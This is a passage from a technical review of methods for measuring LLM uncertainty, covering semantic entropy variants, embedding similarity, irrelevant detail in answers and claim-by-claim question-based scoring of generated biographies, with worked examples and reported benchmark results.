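Evidential Semantic Entropy keeps the strict test but also uses the one-way relations between clusters. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* with a question about whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was written for. Five sampled answers fall into four clusters: George VI (in two spellings), "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. Ordinary semantic entropy treats the two Elizabeth clusters as conflicting answers, although "queen elizabeth" is a vaguer version of "queen elizabeth ii".

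The method uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. The clusters and their relations define five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and any other answer. The method assigns the probability of "queen elizabeth" to the set of the two Elizabeth possibilities. The set of all five receives the total probability of the answers that the model could have given but did not.

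To obtain a score, the method divides each set's probability m(S) equally among its members and takes the entropy of the result:

P(θ) = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over the sets S that contain θ

EVSE(x) = − Σ P(θ) log P(θ), summed over the possibilities θ

In the first version of the example, George VI has a probability of 0.5, the other three clusters have 0.1 each, and 0.2 is left for unseen answers. Elizabeth II receives 0.10 from its own cluster, 0.05 from the vaguer answer and 0.04 from the unseen remainder, or 0.19 in total. The score is 1.27 nats. If all the observed probabilities are half as large, the unseen remainder grows to 0.6 and the score rises to 1.52. Semantic entropy rescales the observed probabilities to add up to one, so it gives 1.07 both times. (The paper prints 2 bits for it, which does not follow from the probabilities listed.)

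The clustering also changes. The algorithm looks for cycles of entailment, merges the clusters in them one pair at a time, and keeps only the entailments that both merged clusters had. This reduced the average number of pairs that shared a cluster without entailing each other from 0.006 to 0.002 with one model and from 0.012 to 0.004 with another. These numbers are small because the answers were short and there were only five per question. The worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of samples, instead of the square.

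Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models on four datasets, with 500 questions for each combination. Their method beat each of seven other methods in significantly more of the 40 experiments than expected by chance. Its margins over semantic entropy were modest. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its AUROC was 0.832 against 0.817 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 0.886 against 0.860 on simple mathematics problems, but slightly lower on SQuAD, at 0.773 against 0.776.

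It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the relations between clusters. The probability of unseen answers, used alone as a score, beat the full method on two of the four datasets for the same Llama model. The ablation study compared ways of computing the final entropy but did not remove either the cluster relations or the probability of unseen answers.

The method fails on long answers for a different reason. Any one long text is extremely improbable, so almost all the probability goes to unseen answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates uncertainty, and they cannot divide by length because the probabilities would no longer add up to one. Ten different answers of 200 tokens might each have a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. If none entails another, the method spreads nearly all the probability evenly over eleven possibilities, and the score is log 11, or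 2.40, whatever the answers contain. In their experiments, the researchers asked for answers as brief as possible.

The method also treats two biographies as competing answers when they share 24 claims and each adds one of its own, because neither entails the other. When there are no one-way entailments and no unseen probability, the method reduces to semantic entropy.

Dong and colleagues also record contradictions. Their method, Logical Graph Uncertainty, passes the probability of each vague answer to the more specific answers that entail it, then computes the entropy over the most specific answers. It multiplies this entropy by one plus the fraction of pairs of those answers that contradict each other. In the example with A, B and C, the specific answers B and C each end up with half the probability. The score is log 2, or 0.69, if B and C are compatible, and 1.39 if they contradict each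 other. The order of the samples does not affect the score.

The method had the best average rank on four question-answering datasets with eight models, and improved AUROC over semantic entropy by up to 7.1%. The gains were largest on questions whose sampled answers entailed or contradicted one another. Long answers would still saturate the score. Ten biographies that each add a different harmless detail score log 10. If every pair contradicts, the score is 2 log 10, or 4.61, whether the biographies give ten different guesses for one birthday or are invented from start to finish.

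### Replacing clusters with degrees of similarity

A graded score can register that two answers are nearly the same. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen and colleagues propose such a score, which they call Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE). It needs a function f that measures how similar two answers are, and a constant τ that controls how strongly the closest answers dominate:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp( f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ )

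The inner sum is an answer's total similarity to all n answers, including itself. The logarithm limits the influence of outliers, and the outer sum averages over the answers. The result is low when most answers have close neighbours. It can be negative, which does not matter for ranking.

Discrete semantic entropy is the special case where f is τ log(1/n) for two answers in the same cluster and minus infinity for any other pair. For each answer, the inner sum then includes 1/n for every answer in its cluster and 0 for the rest, so it equals the cluster's share of the samples, n_c / n. Averaging −log(n_c / n) over the answers gives discrete semantic entropy. In the Canberra example, seven answers contribute −log 0.7, two contribute −log 0.2 and one contributes −log 0.1, and their average is 0.80, as before.

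Graded similarity can distinguish the two sets of biographies with 25 claims, one with a guessed birthday and the other invented throughout. Discrete semantic entropy is log 10 for both when all the dates differ. Suppose f were simply the share of claims on which two answers agree, and τ were 1. The similarity between any two different answers would be 0.96 in the first set and 0 in the second. SNNE would be −3.27 for the first and −2.46 for the second, correctly giving the invented set the higher uncertainty.

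Nguyen and colleagues report gains of this kind on real outputs. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, AUROC rose from discrete semantic entropy's 0.79 to 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.80 to 0.84 with Phi-3-mini. The gain on SQuAD was larger for questions whose answers formed many clusters. On two summarisation tasks, the prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.64. A much simpler score, the average word overlap between samples, reached 0.58, so most of the improvement came from abandoning clusters.

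These results used ROUGE-L as the similarity function, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On summarisation and translation, it did as well as or better than an NLI model and text embeddings. However, the researchers also graded outputs by overlap with reference texts, which may favour a score based on wording. They used shared words for the questions and either ROUGE-L or a comparison of word embeddings for the summaries. ROUGE-L is also a poor guide to small factual differences, since changing a date in a long biography alters one word, while a faithful paraphrase may alter most of them.

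The question-answering outputs averaged only four to five words. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not investigate answers of several sentences or whole paragraphs. They mention a simple way to extend the method, which is to score each sentence separately and combine the results.

### When long answers look too similar

On longer texts, graded measures have had the opposite problem to saturation. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier pairwise methods gave unexpectedly high similarity across all the responses when applied to biographies from six models. The biographies averaged 206 to 307 words and 36 to 52 separate facts, depending on the model.

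In one of their examples, three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman by the model Yi-34B-Chat agree on most points, although one gives 1976 as his year of birth and the others 1977. In another, three biographies of the actor Jonathan Haagensen give three different dates of birth, and one calls him Danish while the others call him Brazilian. The earlier methods rated both sets as low in uncertainty. A strict test that made no errors would put every biography in its own cluster and rate both sets at the maximum, log 3. Neither approach distinguishes the reliable set from the invented one.

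A good uncertainty score should have a correlation with factual accuracy close to −1. For the biographies, the correlation ranged across models from −0.08 to −0.53 for the number of clusters, and from −0.04 to −0.64 for a score based on average pairwise similarity. Semantic entropy with token probabilities did better than either on average, at −0.51 to −0.59, but Zhang and colleagues could compute it for only three of the models.

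These figures show a limit of the saturation calculations in the previous section, which assume a test that makes no mistakes. If every biography had formed its own cluster, the number of clusters would have been constant and could not have correlated with anything, so the clustering must have merged some of them. Texts with 36 to 52 facts seldom agree on everything, so many of those mergers were probably wrong. A lenient or error-prone NLI model can keep long answers below the ceiling by failing to detect their differences.

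Zhang and colleagues do not establish why the similarities were so high. One plausible reason is that biographies of the same person share a name, a profession and a conventional structure, which may outweigh a few conflicting facts. Even short answers that contradict each other can have almost identical embeddings. To address this, Zhang and colleagues checked each sentence against the other samples.

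A score can thus merge answers with different meanings or separate answers that agree. Adjusting the cut-off between "same" and "different" reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose two biographies agree on 24 of 25 claims and contradict each other on the last, while another pair agrees on 23 claims and one biography omits the other two. The proportion of shared claims is 0.96 for the first pair and 0.92 for the second. Any cut-off low enough to accept the harmless omission also accepts the contradiction.

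A better formula for combining the similarities cannot solve this. According to Hoche and colleagues, semantic uncertainty methods share two steps: one function compares each pair of answers and fills a table with the results, and another turns the table into a score. Suppose ten biographies differ only in the birthday and another ten differ only in the supervisor, with no value repeated within a set. If similarity is the share of matching claims, both sets produce the same table, with 0.96 for every pair of different answers, so any formula gives both sets the same score.

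Liang and colleagues state that if two cases look identical where a model's internal computation is measured, no method that uses only that measurement can tell them apart. The same principle applies to a similarity score for whole answers, which does not show which claim is doubtful. A reader who learns that ten biographies are 96% similar still does not know whether to check the birthday or the supervisor.

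## Answers that differ in detail the question did not ask for

A score based on the share of matching claims treats every claim as equally important, but someone who asks a question usually cares about one claim most. A person who asks who wrote *On the Origin of Species* wants a name. "Charles Darwin" and "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" give the same name, so the year is irrelevant detail, meaning content that one can add or remove without changing the answer.

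This suggests counting two answers as the same if they give the same value for whatever the question asks about, here the author's name, regardless of what else they state. We write g(s) for the value that an answer s gives. The relation is transitive because it compares a single value, so it avoids the order-dependent clusters that come from accepting one-way entailment. It also puts answers with conflicting names in different clusters, but it is hard to get a program to find g(s).

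### Why one true detail is enough

Bidirectional entailment does not account for relevance. The short answer about Darwin does not entail the longer one, because the short answer would still be true if he had published the book in 1860. The year being correct does not change this, because entailment depends on what follows from a text, not on whether the text is true. Giving the NLI model the question as context does not help, because the question can fill in what a short answer leaves out but cannot remove the extra detail from a long one.

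Farquhar and colleagues asked a LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model's low-temperature answer was 1 October 1998, and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three samples they show, two give the full date and one gives only the year. The clustering separated the year from the full date, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, while entropy over word sequences did not.

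One version of the date is more precise than the other, and whether that matters depends on why someone asks. A lawyer checking whether a contract predates the launch may need the exact day, while most people would be satisfied with the year. Farquhar and colleagues say that separating the answers would be right in some contexts, but that the distinction is probably irrelevant here.

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives similar examples. One answer to "What do mammals have in common?" describes them as warm-blooded, with hair or fur. Another describes them as warm-blooded with hair, and mentions humans and dogs in brackets. Few readers would think that these answers disagree, but an NLI model found no mutual entailment between them. Grewal and colleagues attribute this to the added examples, though the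 wording could also explain it, since "hair or fur" does not strictly entail "hair".

Such differences are common even in short answers. Dong and colleagues counted the questions for which at least one sampled answer entailed another but was not entailed by it. Averaged over eight models, these made up 64% of questions on TriviaQA and 93% on SQuAD. Some of these cases will be errors by the NLI model, and some of the extra detail will be relevant.

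A few optional details can push semantic entropy close to its maximum measurable value, even when the question has a one-word answer. Suppose every sample correctly names Darwin as the author, and each of five true details appears independently in half of the samples. There are then 32 equally likely versions of the answer, with an entropy of 3.47 nats. With ten samples, the measured entropy can't exceed 2.30 nats, and it would usually be near that limit because only 1.4 pairs of samples would match on average.

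### The shortest and longest correct answers

Hoche and colleagues compared short and long correct answers to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries. They sampled 20 answers to each question, discarded the wrong ones and paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. One of the resulting 1,000 pairs consists of "Charles Darwin." and a full sentence that names Darwin and adds the year of publication.

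The low NLI score reported earlier, 0.29, is the mean entailment probability for these pairs over both directions. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to the same question, and it gave these pairs a mean similarity of 0.80. An encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. A cosine and a probability are on different scales, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.80 does not directly measure how much better the encoder is.

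Extra detail alone cannot explain a score as low as 0.29. If the longer answer always entailed the shorter one and the NLI model recognised this with certainty, the average over the two directions would be at least 0.5. With a mean of 0.29, the model gave the easier direction a probability of at most 0.58. The score is probably low partly because the short answers are fragments. In a separate test, Hoche and colleagues compared complete sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" with bare reference answers such as "Paris", and the mean NLI score was 0.27.

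They then computed semantic entropy with their encoder instead of the NLI model, putting two answers in the same cluster if their similarity exceeded 0.5. The mean AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which involved questions about images. The prompts did not limit the length of the answers, so the samples could vary freely in how much they included.

The gain varied widely across datasets. Mean AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.488 to 0.719 on WebQuestions, both sets of factual questions. These two datasets account for about 70% of the average improvement. AUROC rose only from 0.674 to 0.725 on HotpotQA, and by about 0.03 on each of two of the three image datasets.

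On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues obtained 0.83 with answers of a word or phrase, while the same kind of score reached only 0.577 when models could answer at any length. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and grading, but it fits the idea that added detail and varied form break up the clusters.

### How the encoder learns what to ignore

Hoche and colleagues started from an existing sentence encoder and trained it on three answers at a time. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and a larger language model marked each answer by comparing it with the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of two correct answers, a and p, and one wrong answer, w, all to the same question. The encoder reads the question together with each answer,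 and training reduces this loss:

Loss = max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, p) + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two correct answers, sim(a, p), exceeds the similarity between a and the wrong answer, sim(a, w), by at least 0.2. If sim(a, p) is 0.8 and sim(a, w) is 0.7, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two similarities further apart. The correct answers often differ in length and extra detail, so the encoder has to give those differences little weight. The wrong answer usually has the same topic and a similar structure, so the encoder can separate it only by the fact that makes it wrong.

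Training the encoder helped most when it used wrong answers to the same question as the contrast. With a score computed directly from embedding similarities, the untrained encoder had a mean AUROC of 0.679. Training only on pairs of correct answers lowered it to 0.650. Adding answers to unrelated questions as the contrast raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759.

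Most of the benefit comes from the choice of training pairs rather than from giving the encoder the question. When Hoche and colleagues trained and tested the encoder on answers alone, the mean AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742. Long answers often repeat the question's terms, which may be enough to indicate what the question was.

A further check suggests that the encoder finds the relevant fact. Hoche and colleagues measured how strongly each token influenced the embedding in 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions. The most influential token was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. They trained the encoder only on complete answers, without marking where the relevant fact appeared.

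These results do not isolate the effect of irrelevant detail on AUROC, because the new encoder also handles fragments and rewording better. The encoder also does not help with repeated errors. It gives two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France a similarity of 0.98, correctly treating them as the same answer although both are wrong.

### Why general text embeddings are not enough

A simpler approach uses an encoder not trained for this purpose. Grewal and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers. The two answers about mammals have a similarity of 0.93, so the extra examples hardly affect the score.

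They compared this measure with semantic entropy on NQ-Open, using five short answers per question. For each method, they chose the cut-off that maximised the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Model | Correct answers accepted: semantic entropy | Correct answers accepted: embeddings | Wrong answers accepted: semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted: embeddings |
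|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 78% | 17% | 26% |
| Phi 3.5 | 67% | 76% | 17% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 74% | 23% | 33% |

Using the embeddings increased the share of correct answers recognised but also the share of wrong answers accepted, so much of the change could come from looser cut-offs. The difference between the two shares is a fairer comparison, and it improved by only 0.03 to 0.07. Grewal and colleagues also report that their measure had a consistently higher AUROC than semantic entropy.

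The grading adds some doubt. Grewal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L word overlap with the reference was above 0.3. With the usual form of ROUGE-L, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris", so this correct answer would be marked wrong because of its length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that response length can bias evaluations of uncertainty methods. The prompts asked for brief answers, which should limit the problem here.

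The larger weakness of general embeddings is that they respond more to topic and wording than to the fact in question. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact in each with a plausible wrong one, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. In one pair, Alfred Wallace replaces Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*. The table gives the mean scores for these pairs and for the pairs that agree. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

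| Pair of answers | Same answer? | NLI model | Encoder before training | Encoder after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | yes | 0.29 | – | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and copy with the key fact changed | no | – | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Before training, the encoder rated contradictory answers as far more similar than a sentence and a fragment that gave the same fact. Changing the cut-off cannot correct that ordering. After training, the sentence and fragment scored higher than the contradictory answers, but the gap was small (0.57 against 0.45). The test pairs came from the same collection of questions as the training data, which probably favours the trained encoder.

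Embedding distances can also overstate differences in meaning. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that rewording an answer moves its embedding, so a score based on average distance stays above zero even when every sample means the same thing. It recommends grouping equivalent answers first and then measuring the distances between groups, but the grouping again requires a good test of equivalence.

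Embeddings can still work well when answers are brief. Raveendran and colleagues clustered embeddings instead of using an NLI model, and their method had the best or equal-best AUROC in 15 of 20 model-dataset combinations. Most margins over semantic entropy were small, such as 0.796 against 0.791 for one model on TriviaQA. They also tuned two settings for each combination using answers already marked right or wrong, which the standard method does not require. They told the models to answer "as briefly as possible", which leaves little room for irrelevant detail.

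Other methods isolate the relevant fact before comparing responses. *SAGE* (2026) extracts the final answer from each response and checks whether these answers match. It combines this check with the similarity of the full responses, using a constant c between 0 and 1. At c = 0, responses with different final answers count as entirely separate, and at c = 1, the final answers have no effect. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) criticises NLI clustering as noisy and too sensitive to surface variation. It instead has a language model read all the samples in one call and list the distinct answers.

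### When correct answers do not share a meaning

All of these approaches need a question with one target. Hoche and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning, whatever their length or phrasing. This lets them use two correct answers as an example of equivalent answers without asking anyone to compare the texts.

The assumption is reasonable for "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" It fails for the question about mammals, because one correct answer could mention hair and another that mothers produce milk, and neither is a longer version of the other. Such a pair would train the encoder to treat two different facts as the same. A few of these pairs may do little harm if most questions in the collection have one short answer.

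The assumption fails for a request such as "Tell me about this chemist", which does not specify which detail is the answer, so there is no single value g(s) to extract. The chemist's birthplace, doctoral supervisor and prizes are all relevant, yet a biography can omit any of them and still be a good response.

Training an encoder on biographies would not solve this problem. Suppose a biography counts as correct if all its claims are true. One correct biography gives the birthplace and supervisor, and another gives two prizes. A third, incorrect biography gives the right birthplace but the wrong supervisor. The training objective would require the encoder to place the first closer to the second, with which it shares no claims, than to the third, with which it shares one. The encoder could do this reliably only by knowing which claims are true, so it would be checking facts instead of comparing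 answers.

### Choosing what to mention

The variation between biographies has two sources. A model may be unsure of a fact, or it may know many facts and mention different ones each time. If T stands for the topics that an answer covers and V for what it states about them, the chain rule separates the two:

H(T, V) = H(T) + H(V | T)

H(T) is the entropy of the choice of topics, and H(V | T) is the entropy of the claims once the topics are fixed. The entropy of whole answers includes both, but only H(V | T) reflects doubt about facts.

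The first term can easily outweigh the second. Suppose one model can correctly state 40 facts about a chemist, and each answer gives ten of them, chosen at random. There are about 848 million possible selections, so H(T) is 20.6 nats, while H(V | T) is zero. A second model always covers the same ten topics but picks at random between two versions of each claim, one of them right. Its H(T) is zero and its H(V | T) is 6.9 nats. The first model's entropy is three times as high, even though its claims are always right and half of the second model's are wrong on average.

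Giving credit for partial agreement would not correct this ranking. Two biographies from the first model share 2.5 of their ten claims on average, while two from the second share five. A score based on shared claims would therefore still rate the accurate model as more uncertain.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) draws the same distinction at the level of tokens. It separates uncertainty about which kind of claim comes next, about how to word it, and about its content. Only uncertainty about content suggests a factual error. Semantic entropy reduces the effect of wording but leaves the choice of claim in the score. The proposed alternative, claim-conditioned probability, removes both by dividing the probability of a meaning by the probability of that type of claim:

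P(meaning | claim type) = P(meaning) / P(claim type)

For example, after writing "She was born in", a model might assign a probability of 0.60 to Vienna, 0.36 to 1926 and 0.04 to 1925. The probability of 1926 is low mostly because the model might name a city instead. Given that the model states a year, the probability of 1926 is 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues had the same difficulty with real biographies. A sentence can be tested by having the model write it again from the preceding text and comparing the versions, but in their samples the new sentences often changed the subject, describing the person's family in one and their profession in the next. They interpret this as uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves.

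More generally, Hoche and colleagues warn that disagreement in meaning should not be equated directly with reliability, citing *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*, a May 2026 position paper that two of them co-wrote. The two biography models show how much disagreement and reliability can differ when a request does not specify what to include.

### When a missing detail signals doubt

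Some variation in detail matters, because a model may leave something out or state it vaguely when it is unsure. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) notes that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born. It found that models tend to give specific answers that are often wrong. A method that combined several samples into a coarser answer when the model was uncertain raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for little-known subjects. The comparison counted coarser answers as correct, so part of the gain came from giving less precise answers.

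Varying detail can therefore show which parts of an answer a model is uncertain about. If ten samples give ten different days in August 1961, the entropy over full dates is 2.30 nats, but the entropy over months and years is zero, because the model is uncertain only about the day. An encoder that ignored the day would give a fair score if the user wanted the year, but a misleading one if they needed the exact date.

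Some researchers now train models to use vagueness in this way. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) sets the target level of detail for each question by how much the model's samples agree. It argues that readers can't tell from "probably March 10, 1879" whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, but can tell from a less precise date. The paper covers only questions about single facts.

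With this kind of training, semantic entropy would miss some of a model's uncertainty. If a model is unsure of the day and therefore answers "1998" in all ten samples, the entropy is zero at every level of precision, and the uncertainty shows only in what the answers omit. If the model gives the full date in some samples and only the year in others, as with BSkyB, the difference could reflect either uncertainty about the day or an arbitrary choice of how much detail to include.

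Omissions are harder to interpret in a biography. The model that knows 40 facts and states ten leaves out each fact three times out of four, so a missing supervisor is weak evidence that it does not know the name. A model trained to omit doubtful claims might leave out the supervisor just as often because it is unsure of the name. Asking each model directly who supervised the chemist would help tell them apart, because the first would give the same name every time.

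## Turning each claim into questions

A question such as "Who supervised her doctorate?" fixes the topic, so repeated answers should differ only if the model is unsure of the name. Farquhar and colleagues use such questions to score long texts one claim at a time.

### Why rewriting the next sentence fails

A simpler method would have the model rewrite each sentence several times from the preceding text and cluster the versions. This needs no claim extraction or question writing, but the new versions often change the subject, for example from the person's family to their profession.

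Even a single sentence can then look doubtful when the model knows its facts. A model that is equally likely to continue with any of four facts it knows has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. A model that always continues with the doctoral supervisor, but guesses between two names, has half that entropy, 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues see a parallel with the problem that led to semantic entropy. Asking a specific question removes variation in topic, much as clustering answers by meaning removes variation in wording.

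### From a claim to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The model that wrote the original text gives three new short answers to each question.
4. A program adds the original claim to the three answers and clusters these four items by meaning.
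5. The program calculates discrete semantic entropy for each question and averages the six results.

Farquhar and colleagues include the text before the claim in the prompt for writing questions. They ask for varied questions with short answers, and they rule out yes–no questions and any mention of the specific facts in the claim. They run the prompt twice, asking for three questions each time. Asking for three at once encourages variety, and the second run can cover aspects of the claim that the first missed.

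When answering, the model's prompt again includes the preceding text, along with the user's request. The model has to reply in as few words as possible, such as just a name or a place, because GPT-4 otherwise tended to give long answers full of qualifications.

Adding the original claim to the new answers makes the score depend on what the text states. Suppose a biography names Weiss as the chemist's supervisor, but all three new answers name Huber. The new answers alone have an entropy of 0, which would make the claim look safe. Including the claim raises the entropy to 0.56.

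Farquhar and colleagues cluster with the DeBERTa NLI model, which gave a higher AUROC on their training data than the alternatives. It finds slightly fewer true matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they relax the test and count two items as a match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The relaxed test also suits comparing the original full-sentence claim with new answers only a few words long. As with other one-way tests, the result can depend on the order of the items.

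GPT-4 often declined to answer, which the other models in the paper rarely did. If more than half of the answers to a question contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", the program sets the entropy to its maximum. Without this rule, three replies of "unknown" would form one cluster and the original claim another, giving an entropy of only 0.56. But if a biography correctly states that the date of someone's death is unknown, the rule wrongly gives that claim the highest possible uncertainty when the answers are consistently "unknown".

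### A worked example

Four items can form only five patterns of cluster sizes, so each question has one of five possible scores. The table applies these scores to two claims from an imaginary biography of a chemist. One claim, that she was born in Vienna, is true, and the model invented the other, that she studied under Weiss.

| Cluster sizes | Entropy | Questions about the birthplace | Questions about the supervisor |
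|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over six questions | | 0.32 | 1.02 |

For the birthplace, four of the questions produce only answers that agree with the claim. Another asks where she grew up, and one of its answers is Graz. The last asks about her family background, not her birthplace. Its answers mention her father's trade, the family's religion and a brother, so no two match. This question adds 0.23 to the average, most of the claim's final score. If it had been the only question, the claim would have received the maximum score despite being true.

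The model's answers about the supervisor are guesses, and they rarely agree with the claim or with one another. The average entropy is about three times as high as for the birthplace.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on which cluster contains the original claim. If two answers name Weiss and one names Huber, the sizes are three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. If all three name Huber, the sizes and the entropy are the same, although the model now contradicts the claim every time. A claim that the model contradicted this way on all six questions would score 0.56, well below the 1.02 for scattered guesses. That ordering fits the aim of detecting arbitrary answers, but a reader looking for errors would probably want the opposite.

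### The test on 21 biographies

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 extracted 150 claims, and the researchers agreed with how it had divided every text. They checked the claims by hand and found 45 of them false. The biographies averaged seven claims and 442 characters, or about 70 words, much shorter than those in the LUQ experiments. Even so, at 18 new answers per claim, scoring one biography takes about 130 answers.

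The researchers compared semantic entropy with two baselines. In the first, they asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and used its yes or no as the score. In the second, a version of a method called P(True), they showed GPT-4 the newly generated answers as "brainstormed ideas" and asked whether the original answer was true. They repeated this ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score.

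Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either baseline. The yes-no check has a built-in disadvantage because it sorts claims into two groups and cannot rank them within each group. P(True) is the more informative comparison. It uses questions and new answers produced in the same way as those for semantic entropy, so semantic entropy's advantage over it probably comes from measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

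The researchers also removed the most uncertain claims step by step and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy until they had removed 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. At that point 120 claims remain, so each one accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and this lead may depend on a few claims.

A test this small can reveal a large difference between methods but cannot measure it precisely. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, by a standard approximation. The approximation treats the claims as independent, but claims from the same biography are related, so the real margin is probably wider. The test also covers only short biographies written by a single model.

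Farquhar and colleagues consider question writing the main source of errors in the procedure. Some questions are poorly targeted, and a set of questions can miss an obvious aspect of the claim.

### When a claim has no good question

Better prompts may not be enough to fix the questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that some claims are too small to have a good question. Disagreement between answers suggests an error only if the question has one right answer, and a very small claim may not have such a question.

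The paper's example claim is "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If the model answers "comedian" three times, those answers form one cluster and the claim forms another, so the entropy is 0.56 even though the claim and the answers are all true. "Who worked as an actor?" is a worse question because thousands of people would be correct answers.

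A narrower question gives the answer away. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the whole claim, and "What was Katherine Ryan's relation to the profession of acting?" effectively does too. Bouchard and colleagues consider such questions useless for checking a claim, which is a slight overstatement because a model can still answer "no". But a yes–no question turns the procedure into the simple check that did worse than semantic entropy in the biography experiment.

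Published prompts and outputs contain both problems. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) gives its question-writing model several examples to imitate. One, "What theme does George Orwell's novel 1984 explore?", has many right answers. Another, "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?", repeats the claim it is supposed to test.

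Bakman and colleagues also list the 17 claims that GPT-4o-mini extracted from a five-sentence description of the games company Blizzard Entertainment. Four of them each name a successful franchise, such as "Warcraft" or "Diablo". A question asking for a successful Blizzard franchise has at least four right answers, so a model that knows them all could give a different one each time. A question asking when the company was founded has only one right answer, 1991. The objection therefore applies mainly to claims about one item in a list, such as a profession, a prize or a film role, and much less to dates and birthplaces.

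### How large a claim should be

One solution is to keep the list together. Bouchard and colleagues point out that the full sentence "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" can be turned into a good question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" The only right answer is the complete list.

Their experiments offer some support. Question-based scores, which did poorly overall, had a higher AUROC for sentences than for single claims in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. However, they used two questions per sentence and only one per claim, so the extra question may explain part of the difference. Their version also compares the new answers only with one another, so a claim appears reliable even if the answers consistently contradict it.

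Larger claims bring back some of the problems of whole answers. "Comedian and writer" and "comedian and presenter" overlap, but neither entails the other, so even the relaxed test separates them. A sentence also counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues generated with GPT-4o-mini, 65% of claims were correct but only 35% of sentences were. A warning about a sentence that lists five professions also doesn't show which of them to check.

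The gap between those two percentages would be even larger if errors occurred independently. The responses in the study had about five claims per sentence. If each claim independently had a 65% chance of being right, a five-claim sentence would be entirely right only about 12% of the time. The actual figure is higher partly because sentences vary in length, and probably also because errors tend to occur together, which makes flagging a whole sentence less wasteful.

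Dividing claims further has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example that California and New York implemented a ban on plastic bags. This splits easily into one claim for each state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson don't evaluate how small the claims are, partly because earlier research did not find that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

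The uniqueness objection suggests that the question-based method should stop dividing a claim when a further split would leave it without a question that has one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues' claims may already be closer to this size. Bouchard and colleagues say each of those claims contains several smaller ones, and suggest that questions may work better with claims of intermediate size.

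### What claim extraction loses or distorts

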